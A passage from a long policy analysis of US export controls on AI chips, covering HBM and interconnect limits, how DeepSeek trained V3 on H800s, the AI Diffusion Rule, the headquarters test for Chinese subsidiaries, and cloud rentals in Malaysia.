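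That last point is weaker than it looks because Hess links the decision to a general memory shortage in China, and 2026 has been a record year for Chinese memory makers, so prices are high for reasons that have little to do with the rule. Processors are scarce too, since controls on lithography and other tools limit how many advanced ones Chinese factories can make, and extra HBM is of little use without them. If CXMT reaches mass production in 2027, a sharp rise in the output of Chinese AI chips soon afterwards would mean that memory was probably the limit, while little change would mean that processors probably were.

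Critics of the rule can cite the same facts as evidence that it speeds up substitution. Without it, Cambricon and T-Head could buy proven memory from South Korea, and CXMT would have to compete with SK Hynix while discarding most of what it makes. The rule instead gives CXMT customers who have almost no other supplier, and their orders pay for the production experience it needs. BIS would answer that China has sought a self-sufficient chip industry for decades and would have tried to make HBM anyway. Both arguments have some force. China's goal predates the rule, but guaranteed customers very likely help it get there sooner.

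The two halves of the rule depend on each other. The memory control increases the incentive to make HBM in China, and the tool controls are supposed to keep Chinese companies from doing so. CXMT had small-scale production within about twenty months, so the memory control alone appears to cause a delay of a few years. Whether the delay lasts longer depends mostly on chipmaking tools, many of which come from countries that BIS exempted.

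### Congress and the allied exemption

Congress may soon narrow the gap left by the exemption. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, is intended to bring allies' controls on tools for China up to the American level. Kwon reports that it covers ASML's immersion lithography machines, which print fine patterns through a layer of water, and the bonding tools that manufacturers use to join the layers of an HBM stack. The new restrictions would not apply to existing plants in China whose owners are based outside China and other countries of concern. This would protect Samsung and SK Hynix, but the bill does not grant them their licences for 2027.

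The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the House version contains the MATCH Act and that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days. The bill was not yet law on 9 December.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which cited Politico. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that existing European controls were effective, with no leakage. Even if that is true, it does not settle the dispute, because the Netherlands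 may license ASML to sell machines to China that Washington would have refused.

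## Connections between chips: the speed limit of 2022 and its removal

High-bandwidth memory keeps a single processor busy, but training a large model takes thousands of processors that constantly exchange results, and they sit idle while they wait for them. In October 2022 BIS therefore made the speed of a chip's links to other chips part of its test for AI processors. Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling to China, and a year later BIS dropped the criterion.

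### What processors exchange in a training step

Each training step runs a batch of text through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the model's weights. Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion weights on 1,024 H100 processors, eight to a server. Each server holds one copy of the model and processes 32,000 tokens per step. The copy is too big for one processor, so the company splits every layer across the server's eight processors, which have to add up their partial results before continuing.

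If the model has 80 layers and represents each token as 8,192 two-byte numbers, the processors do this four times per layer in each step. With the usual method, each processor sends 1.75 times the size of the result each time:

8,192 × 2 bytes × 1.75 × 4 × 80 ≈ 9.2 megabytes per token

For 32,000 tokens, each processor exchanges about 294 gigabytes per step. The arithmetic takes about 4.2 seconds if the chip runs at 40 per cent of its peak. The table shows how long the exchange takes over different links, including those of the H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

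| Link | Speed in one direction | Time to send 294 GB |
|---|---|---|
| H100 to others in its server | 450 GB/s | 0.7 seconds |
| H800 to others in its server | 200 GB/s | 1.5 seconds |
| Network card to another server | 50 GB/s | 5.9 seconds |

If the processors cannot calculate and communicate at the same time, the H800 takes about 17 per cent longer per step than the H100. Splitting the layers across separate servers would roughly double the H100's time per step, so engineers try to keep this traffic inside a server.

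The servers also have to combine their changes to the weights. They do this only once per step, and each processor sends about 35 gigabytes, which takes 0.7 seconds over the network card. This second exchange can run over slower links, and it is the one that matters for training across distant sites.

### Two conditions, and a way out

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted a chip only if its links carried at least 600 gigabytes per second and its arithmetic performance reached at least 4,800 on a measure that BIS later refined into TPP. The link speed was the total in both directions across every connection except those to memory.

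Nvidia's A100, its main data-centre chip before the H100, scored 4,992 on the first measure, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS seems to have set the thresholds just low enough to cover it. The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so it left out chips that are fast but hard to combine, such as graphics cards for games.

The rule also let Nvidia choose what to cut. Within about a month, Chinese sellers were advertising the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). The rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600 gigabytes per second, but Nvidia said that the A800 could not be programmed to exceed the limit. The H800 followed, with links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

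Nvidia had a strong reason to sell the A800, with its slower links between chips, because it had expected the controls to affect about $400 million of sales in a single quarter (Fortune, 2023). Wayne Lam, an analyst, told Reuters that the A800 was a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. The slower links would hardly have affected buyers who needed only a few chips.

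### How DeepSeek trained V3 on the slower chips

DeepSeek, an AI company in Beijing and Hangzhou, showed how much of that loss good engineering could recover. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called "experts", and use eight of them for each token, plus one additional expert that processes every token.

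This design reduces arithmetic but requires a lot of communication, because the experts in a layer are spread over 64 processors in eight servers. DeepSeek found that communication would take about as long as computation, so doing one after the other would have roughly doubled the training time.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains which choices were responses to the hardware. During training, DeepSeek avoided splitting layers across processors, as in the example above, because this was inefficient over the H800's slower links. To fit the model into memory without splitting layers, the engineers recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them.

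They also wrote a schedule that lets a processor calculate on one group of tokens while it sends and receives another, so most of the communication took place during calculation. They halved the traffic to the experts by sending tokens as 8-bit numbers, and they limited each token to experts on at most four of the eight servers. A token crosses the network once for each of those servers, then travels to the right processors over internal links, which even on an H800 are about four times as fast as the network.

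Zhao and colleagues also say that the eight 400-gigabit network cards in each server compensate for the slower links. This seems overstated, since Nvidia's standard H100 server has eight such cards too.

These methods required DeepSeek to set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, or 15 per cent, for communication. Its schedule needed two copies of the weights, and its engineers had to write low-level code for the chip. But the network between servers would have been just as slow with H100s, so DeepSeek would probably have done some of this work anyway. Nobody trained the same model on H100s for comparison, so the 15 per cent does not measure the effect of the export rule.

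The published figures suggest that the remaining loss was modest. DeepSeek needed 180,000 processor-hours per trillion tokens, and Zhao and colleagues estimated that training took about 250 billion operations per token. Each processor therefore performed about 390 trillion useful operations per second, or 39 per cent of its 16-bit peak. That share is ordinary for a large training run, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, for which the peak is twice as high.

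The whole run took 2.788 million processor-hours. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per processor-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek bought the H800 while it was legal to sell, so this figure is weak evidence about whether the export controls work, though it is often quoted as evidence that they failed.

The number of chips may have limited DeepSeek more than the speed of the links between them did. Its network design could in theory connect 16,384 processors, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints", which they do not name, kept it to just over 2,000.

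### Why BIS dropped the test

In October 2023 BIS explained that some chips outside the original rule were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones. It removed the speed of a chip's links from the test, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence regardless of link speed. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the link-speed parameter, but the new control text does not contain it, and BIS's own summary lists it as removed.

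*Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the change as replacing link speed with "performance density", which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also restricted if its performance density is 5.92 or more.

The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. As with the HBM limit, dividing the product into smaller ones does not avoid the density limit. Four chips a quarter of the size would each have a TPP of about 3,950, below the main threshold, but each would still need a licence because its density would be the same. For a band of weaker chips below these limits, sellers to China had to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to review the sale.

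Dropping the link-speed test was enough to restrict the A800 and H800, because both chips have a TPP above 4,800. Officials said that the density threshold would capture them, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, but its purpose was to prevent future workarounds.

Dropping the speed test also extended the controls to chips it had been designed to exclude. One was Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with a TPP of about 5,300 and no fast links to other cards. BIS softened the change by letting sellers use the notification procedure for chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

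As with the H800, Nvidia cut the feature that BIS measured and kept the others. The H20 had far less computing power than the H800, but its links between chips returned to the full 900 gigabytes per second.

The link-speed limit failed partly because of how BIS wrote it. The rule restricted only chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic performance and link speed, so Nvidia could sell a chip with the full arithmetic performance of an H100 and slower links. At 400 gigabytes per second, those links were still fast enough for serious training. Judging by the table, a limit of 100 gigabytes per second would have hindered training much more. DeepSeek's success with moderately slower links does not prove that a severe reduction would have been harmless.

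Even so, arithmetic speed is a better target than communication speed. Engineers can reduce the delay from slow links by running communication at the same time as computation, and DeepSeek has published its communication code, which other developers with slow links can build on. Software can also reduce the arithmetic a model needs, but it cannot make a chip exceed its peak number of operations per second.

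Links have become more valuable since then, particularly for running models. Zhao and colleagues estimated that V3 could produce at most 67 tokens per second for a user if its processors communicated at 50 gigabytes per second. At 900 gigabytes per second, the speed in a newer Nvidia system that joins 72 processors, the limit would be about 1,200 tokens. These theoretical figures assume ideal conditions, but they suggest why Huawei sells a system that joins 384 of its own processors with optical links, making up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. A speed limit on imported processors would not affect that system.

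### Switches, transceivers and undersea cables in 2026

DeepSeek connected its servers with InfiniBand, a fast networking technology that Nvidia sells, so the equipment that helped it work around the slower chips was largely American. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents US chipmakers, counts networking and optical connectors among the critical components of AI hardware. Yet the United States appears to have no general export control on such equipment for AI data centres.

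BIS classifies network switches as telecommunications equipment, not as computers. When a commenter asked about a switch containing a part that met the control thresholds for AI chips, BIS answered that those controls were not intended for telecommunications equipment. A switch can still need a licence because of its buyer or end use, as with hard drives, or because of its encryption.

BIS did set one lower link-speed limit in 2022. According to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*, it created a category for less powerful chips that included any with links of 150 gigabytes per second or more. These chips need a licence mainly for destinations such as Iran and North Korea, so the category does not restrict ordinary sales to China.

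Optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light for fibre cables, are a poor target for American export controls because Chinese companies are among the largest makers. American companies have more leverage over parts inside the transceivers, especially the signal-processing chips that Broadcom and Marvell design. But restricting those chips would also disrupt American data centres, which buy many finished transceivers from China.

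Most American restrictions on networks concern equipment and companies entering the United States. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, stopped authorising new telecoms equipment from Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE in November 2022. Without authorisation, companies cannot import or sell the equipment in the United States. The ban protects American networks, but it does not stop Chinese buyers from getting American switches.

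Under a 1921 law, anyone who wants to land an undersea cable in the United States needs a licence from the FCC, which consults security agencies. Under rules adopted in August 2025, the FCC presumes that it will refuse applicants controlled by a "foreign adversary" such as China, and it bars newly licensed cables from using equipment from suppliers such as Huawei.

Export controls play a smaller part here. In 2021 BIS put HMN Technologies, a Chinese cable builder that once belonged to Huawei, on the Entity List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American parts. Neither this listing nor FCC licensing gives Washington control over a cable between Malaysia and China, because such a cable needs no FCC licence and its owners may be able to build it without American equipment.

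### Training across distant sites

Research in 2025 and 2026 suggests that developers may not need very fast lines to train one model at several sites, which would make controls on long-distance connections less important. Each site can keep its own copy of the model, train it for many steps and only then exchange the changes. The heavy traffic within each layer stays inside the site.

For the model with 70 billion weights, one set of changes to the weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A line carrying 100 gigabits per second needs about 11 seconds to send it. If a training step takes five seconds, exchanging changes after every step would make the run more than three times as long. Exchanging them after every hundred steps would add about 2 per cent, and compression could reduce this.

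The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse, and most published experiments have used models much smaller than the most advanced ones. The method is better suited to some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at a task. Distant sites can generate many of these attempts with little communication.

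A speed limit on lines between sites would therefore have to be so low to prevent joint training that it would also restrict ordinary traffic between businesses. Fast links within each site still matter, so a shortage of good switches or processors would slow training at any site.

The legal difficulty is that a rule may count each site separately. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system within a space of 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a few large houses. In 2023 it added that the definition does not cover computers connected over long distances through the internet. Two sites in China could therefore each stay below the limit and still train one model together. BIS's November 2026 rule introduced a separate legal term, "linked data centers", for chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

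## Chips sold to Chinese-owned companies abroad, 2023 to 2026

Suppose a Beijing company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur wants to buy 1,000 H100s for a data centre in Malaysia, where the chips will stay. Since November 2023 the seller has needed a US licence under the headquarters test, because the buyer's parent company is based in China. But in May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the rule that by then contained this requirement, and for a year exporters could not be sure whether the requirement still applied.

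### What changed in November 2023

BIS's 2022 rule restricted chips sent to China and to certain companies on the Entity List. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary was neither in China nor one of those companies, so a seller could supply it freely unless the chips were going on to China.

The headquarters test closed this gap on 17 November 2023. It applies to a buyer's ultimate parent as well as the buyer, which matters because companies often own subsidiaries through several layers. If the Beijing company owns the Kuala Lumpur buyer through a chain of companies in Hong Kong and Singapore, the ultimate parent is still in Beijing.

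The outcome of an order could therefore depend on who owned the buyer. A Malaysian-owned company could buy 1,000 H100s without a licence. In Vietnam, where every buyer needed one, BIS's default was to approve a local company's application and refuse a Chinese subsidiary's.

The test depended on sellers to find out who owned their customers. If a seller in Malaysia misidentified the owner or did not check, BIS received no application and might never learn of the sale. In January 2025, BIS justified a much larger system partly by citing credible public reporting that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries without destination controls.

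### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to send the most powerful class of AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country, the buyer and the quantity. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 partners formed a trusted group. The partners were the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies with their headquarters and ultimate parent in this group could generally buy chips there without a licence after certifying that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent an outsider enough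 computing power to train one of the most advanced models. Existing restrictions stayed in place for China, the other D:5 countries and Macau. Every other country, including Malaysia, India and Poland, faced limits on computing power.

| Limit outside the trusted group | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's purchases in a year without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country's allocation for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
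| The same allocation, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved national operator in one country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

These figures are all close to round numbers of H100s, so BIS probably began with chip counts and converted them. A buyer of newer chips would reach the limits with fewer of them. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that the TPP of some members' products had nearly quadrupled in two years. If chips were four times as powerful as the H100, the yearly limit without a licence would fall to about 425 chips.

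BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation and refuse them after that. A Malaysian-owned company that wanted 1,000 H100s could use the small-order exception, while one that wanted 10,000 would need a licence, and its order would use up a fifth of Malaysia's allocation.

The small-order limit of 1,700 H100s was too low for training an advanced model to be practical. The rule set the threshold for such a model at 10²⁶ operations, about 27 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 1,700 H100s would need nearly five years to perform that many operations. A country's full allocation of 50,000 could do it in about two months, but only if one developer used all of them.

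### Approved operators and model weights

A data centre operator that wanted more chips could apply for one of two kinds of approval. One kind, "national" approval, covered data centres in a particular country, and chips supplied under it did not count towards that country's allocation. BIS set each national operator's limits about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

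Only companies from the trusted group could get a "universal" approval, which let them build almost anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries. They could put at most 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the trusted group, and at most 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. An American cloud company with computing power equal to a million H100s could therefore place the equivalent of up to 70,000 in Malaysia.

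To gain approval, operators had to commit to security measures that BIS could verify. Applicants for national approval also had to disclose business ties to governments and military organisations in China and other D:5 countries. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval. The baseline security obligations were due to apply from 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*.

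The rule also required a licence for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the training without needing the chips, and can send the copy anywhere at once. BIS would by default refuse licences to companies based outside the trusted group. It exempted models with published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one. Foreign customers could still use American models through an app or programming interface, since the developer keeps the weights.

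The Chinese subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur still could not use the small-order exception, and BIS would presumably still refuse it a licence. But the requirement was now in a different part of the regulations, and this change mattered a few months later.

### Why industry and allies objected

The Semiconductor Industry Association asked the Trump administration in April 2025 to rethink the rule. It complained that BIS had held no formal consultation and that the controls covered gaming products and older chips with no connection to national security. It also doubted that BIS had enough staff to run a worldwide licensing system.

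The association made some of its strongest points about the country limits. India and Luxembourg had the same allocation, which works out at one H100 for about every 13 people in Luxembourg and one for every 29,000 in India. A single large cloud company could use up a country's allocation, so each company would have a reason to apply early and ask for more than it needed. The association also warned that the same computing power could be counted repeatedly as unfinished chips moved between factories and packaging plants.

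BIS had a partial answer on India, because approved operators could install far more chips than the country's allocation, and several could operate in the same country. But a country's access to chips then depended on whether BIS approved particular companies. The association thought the universal approvals would favour a few very large cloud companies over their smaller American competitors.

It also objected to the choice of trusted countries, saying that BIS had left out more than twenty NATO allies. The correct number is 19, including Poland and Czechia, but BIS did pass over the lists of friendly countries it uses for other controls. The new list included ten of the European Union's 27 members. A German company that bought chips under the exemption had to promise not to pass them to a Polish company without BIS's permission, although the two countries share a single market. Partner and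 allied governments also protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The association predicted that buyers facing these limits would turn to other suppliers, and pointed to the expansion of Alibaba and Huawei in foreign cloud markets. This was a reasonable long-term worry, but in the short term Chinese companies lacked the memory and manufacturing capacity to replace American chips on a large scale. Many buyers would therefore probably have accepted the limits or waited.

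### An announcement that left a gap

In May 2025, the month compliance was due to begin, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It promised one regulation to formally repeal the rule and another to replace it. BIS did not formally repeal most of the rule until November 2026, so the text remained in the EAR, unenforced, for eighteen months.

The headquarters test got caught up in this because of how BIS had drafted the rule. In 2023 BIS had put the test in section 744.23 of the EAR, among the controls on particular users and uses. The Diffusion Rule moved the test for the most powerful chips to section 742.6 and made it part of the new worldwide requirement. Exporters then had two ways to read the announcement:

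- BIS had stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, and the headquarters test for these chips was now part of it, so the Kuala Lumpur subsidiary could buy without a licence.
- BIS had stopped enforcing only what was new in 2025, and the headquarters test dated from 2023, so the subsidiary still needed one.

Under the first reading, the subsidiary would have needed a licence for a class of weaker AI chips, because the test for those chips had stayed in section 744.23, but not for Nvidia's best chips. This odd result makes it less likely that BIS intended that reading. But an exporter could reasonably have taken a promise not to enforce a rule to cover everything in it. The law firm Crowell & Moring confirms that the announcement left the trade unsure whether BIS had suspended the older controls too, and Greenberg Traurig warned of inadvertent violations.

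Nvidia had less reason for doubt. A company official told Freifeld and Potkin (2026) of Reuters that the Commerce Department had sent it a letter that clearly required a licence, so it could not ship these chips to Chinese subsidiaries. BIS can use such letters to bind one company without changing the regulations for everyone. The effect on other sellers is less clear, since many buyers get Nvidia's chips inside servers made by other companies.

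On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the announcement counted as a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. As Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, the non-enforcement policy therefore could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. They expected little practical change because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything, but exporters now had another reason to wonder which rules applied.

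### The guidance of 31 May 2026

An unsigned paper dated on a Friday circulated in Washington and said of sales to Chinese subsidiaries that "the floodgates have quietly opened". BIS settled the question that Sunday by adopting the second reading in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Under that reading, the licence requirement had applied since November 2023 to every destination outside the United States, and the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never covered buyers with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent.

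China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting the chip supply chain. Trade lawyers expected a smaller effect because they thought the guidance clarified an existing rule, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026).

The guidance was less strict about chips already in place. The EAR normally forbid anyone to use, store or service an item if they know that someone exported it illegally, which could have forced data centres to shut down their servers. BIS said that, "until further notice", "bona fide" operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips. Rosenbaum and Levitt note that BIS did not define the term "bona fide". The concession does not mention new shipments, so a replacement for a failed processor would presumably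 need a licence.

This avoided disruption for operators who had relied on the announcement in good faith. It also let Chinese subsidiaries keep training models on whatever they had bought during the year of uncertainty.

BIS gave sellers no similar assurance. It directed them to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, through which companies report their own violations in the hope of a lighter penalty. Greenberg Traurig thought this might mean that BIS expected exporters to review their past sales. A seller that disclosed a violation would give BIS evidence it might otherwise never find. If BIS brought a case, the seller would have a better excuse than Seagate had, because BIS's own announcement had caused much of the confusion.

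### How many chips did Chinese subsidiaries buy?

Nobody has published a reliable count. The only figure comes from an unnamed source in the chip industry, whom Freifeld and Potkin describe as having deep knowledge of the supply chain. The source estimated that sellers had exported hundreds of thousands of the chips during the year. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote that Chinese companies had been buying them "very likely at scale".

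If the estimate is right, the gap was very large. Even 200,000 chips only as powerful as the H100 would be four times Malaysia's allocation for 2025 to 2027 under the Diffusion Rule, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are more powerful. But one anonymous estimate is weak evidence, and Nvidia's account of its letter gives some reason to doubt the estimate, at least for direct sales.

It is also uncertain who the buyers were. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* mentions Alibaba as a company that could have bought such servers through foreign subsidiaries, but that is not evidence that it did. According to the article, officials worried that these purchases were legal. On BIS's account they were not, because the licence requirement never lapsed. On 2 June, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim blamed the administration for letting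 the most advanced chips reach Chinese companies through outdated rules.

BIS would have trouble making its own count because sellers who thought they needed no licence did not apply for one. The Diffusion Rule would have given BIS some of this information, since it required sellers to notify BIS of small-order shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

McGuire pointed to a second gap. BIS had required TSMC and other chip manufacturers to carry out extra checks to ensure they were not making advanced AI chips for Chinese front companies. He said the 2025 announcement had weakened this requirement too, and that the guidance did not restore it. A Chinese company that can have its own chip designs made in Taiwan has less need to buy Nvidia's chips.

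### Who counts as a Chinese company?

The headquarters test is easy to apply to a wholly owned subsidiary but harder to apply to other buyers. The answers here are based on the test's wording, which BIS or a court might read differently.

The test would treat two carmakers with the same Chinese investor differently. Geely, of Hangzhou, bought 49.9 per cent of Malaysia's Proton in 2017, while a Malaysian group kept 50.1 per cent. Because Proton's headquarters and parent are both Malaysian, the test would not require a licence for chips sold to it. Volvo Cars has its headquarters in Gothenburg, but Geely's holding company owns most of it. A seller would therefore need a licence to supply H100s to a Volvo data centre in Sweden, even though Sweden was in the trusted group of 2025.

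An investor with a 30 per cent stake may still control a company by choosing most of its directors if thousands of small shareholders own the rest. The test for a "parent" includes no percentage that would settle whether this investor is one. BIS set a 50 per cent threshold in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, a separate rule for companies owned by those on the Entity List.

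Suppose the founder of a Beijing AI company moves to Singapore with the senior managers and sets up a new parent company there, while most of the engineers stay in Beijing. The founder's nationality is irrelevant because the test concerns the company's headquarters. The new parent would seem to pass if the managers run the group from Singapore and no Chinese company owns it. If the Beijing company still owns the new parent, it fails. A Singapore office with a few staff who carry out decisions made in Beijing is harder to classify. The guidance gives no criteria for weighing a registered address against the place where managers work, so a seller would have to decide using evidence that comes mostly from the buyer.

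A joint venture may have no obvious ultimate parent, as when a Chinese cloud company and a Malaysian telecoms operator each own half of a data centre company in Johor. A cautious seller would apply for a licence, while a less cautious one could argue that the venture is Malaysian. If the Chinese company owned 51 per cent, that argument would be very weak. In either case, the venture could not simply hand the servers over to its Chinese partner, because that would be an in-country transfer to a company with a Chinese headquarters.

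The law on selling chips to a shell company is usually clear, but it can be hard to find out who owns or controls the company. Suppose a Malaysian company has one local director, no employees and money from Shenzhen. If a Chinese company owns it through any number of intermediaries, the seller needs a licence. If the local director owns the shares on paper but has secretly agreed to act for a Chinese company, the ownership records may list no Chinese parent. The licence requirement could still apply because the chips are really for the Chinese company, but the seller would have to discover the agreement. Crowell & Moring advises exporters to trace a customer's ultimate beneficial owners, the people who really profit from or control it, because a company register may list only a nominee.

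BIS's November 2026 rule makes some of these checks unnecessary. Morrison Foerster reports that advanced chips bound for Malaysia now need a licence regardless of who owns the buyer, except for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.

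## Renting chips in Malaysia and Indonesia

For years, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could rent advanced chips from a Malaysian owner, even though it needed a US licence to buy them. BIS allowed this because of a position it had taken in 2009.

### Why renting was not an export

In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to cloud computing, in which customers run programs on someone else's machines over the internet. BIS answered in January 2009 with an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the regulations to the facts a company describes. It reasoned that selling time on a computer is a service and not an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

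The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. It was also not the exporter of whatever the customer computed. BIS thought that the customer gained the main benefit from taking the results away, but that a foreign customer could not be the "exporter" either, because the EAR define an exporter as someone in the United States. The results could therefore leave the country with no one responsible as their exporter.

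According to DeButts (2014), BIS issued two more opinions on cloud services, in 2011 and 2014. The 2014 opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers software that customers use on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS found that this involved no export of software. Even foreign government agencies could use certain restricted encryption programs on an American server without a licence.

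The opinions had limits. A provider that sends controlled software, unpublished manuals or technical advice to a customer is exporting them. An American also needs a licence to provide any service that he knows will directly help to make missiles in certain countries, including China, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Treasury sanctions may forbid a service that the EAR allow.

The chips also had to reach the data centre lawfully, and BIS could attach conditions to them at that point. In 2009 some computers came with restrictions on which nationalities could use them. BIS said that these restrictions still applied if the owner used the computer to provide a cloud service. It waived them where a cloud shifted work between so many machines that nobody could tell who was using which. That exception fits AI rentals badly, because a developer usually reserves particular servers for months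 and the operator knows which machines the developer is using.

The 2023 chip rules did not include Indonesia or Malaysia among the destinations that required a licence, so a locally owned company in either country could buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them out.

### Sixty hard drives to Kuala Lumpur

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, according to *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) in the Wall Street Journal. Their employer, an AI developer the article does not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. They loaded the data from the drives onto the servers, planning to train a model there and take it back to China.

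The 60 drives held a total of 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* (2025) gives 4.8 petabytes because it assumes that each drive held 80 terabytes. The lower figure is almost certainly right. No hard drive on sale in 2025 held 80 terabytes, while 80 terabytes spread over 60 drives is about 1.3 terabytes each, an ordinary size for a portable drive. Even the lower figure is more than the text that DeepSeek used to train V3, which would take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token.

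According to Huang and Lin, the engineers chose to fly because sending such volumes over the internet could take months. Whether it would depends on the connection:

| Sustained speed | 80 terabytes | 4.8 petabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 74 days | 12 years |
| 1 gigabit per second | 7.4 days | 15 months |
| 10 gigabits per second | 18 hours | 44 days |

A direct flight takes about six and a half hours. If the engineers copied to all the drives at once, filling them would take two or three hours, and reading them in Malaysia would take about the same. Allowing a full day for the trip, carrying the drives moved data at an average of about 7.4 gigabits per second. The estimate of "months" to send the data online is plausible if the company had only an ordinary international connection, but a dedicated 10-gigabit line would have been about as fast as flying the drives over.

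The engineers returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the model's weights. Customs searches for hard drives would not have kept the finished model out of the country, because even a 100-megabit-per-second connection could have sent 500 gigabytes in about 11 hours.

Moving the data was also a small part of the work. The engineers had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because major changes would be hard to make once they had left China. If each server had the usual eight chips, the company had about 2,400 chips. If those were as fast as DeepSeek's H800s, the company could have repeated the training of DeepSeek's V3 model in seven weeks.

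The developer took steps to hide its identity. In July 2024, it had used the same data centre through a Singaporean subsidiary. Later that year, as Nvidia and its vendors tightened their audits of chip users, the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. Its engineers also split the drives between four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs, whereas the year before they had carried them in one.

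BIS did not require a licence for an ordinary rental, although this looks like the behaviour of a company breaking the law. The developer and the data centre may have feared the suppliers more than BIS, since a vendor that disliked an audit could refuse to sell the data centre more servers. Huang and Lin write that the layers of intermediaries make it hard to tell whether anyone broke a rule.

A lease of whole servers may not legally count as a service. The 2009 opinion was about customers using machines that someone else ran. If a customer takes control of 300 servers and its own engineers work on them in person, the arrangement is closer to an in-country transfer, which would need a licence under the headquarters test. BIS does not appear to have said publicly which leases it would treat as transfers.

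Malaysia's trade ministry looked into the report, according to *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), an AFP story in Fortune. Malaysia had no duty to enforce American export law, and the trade was growing quickly. Huang and Lin report that the country imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024. One investor put $5 million into a fund that found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia and then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers. The fund's managers had told him to move fast "before the rules tighten up".

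### An Indonesian owner and a customer in Shanghai

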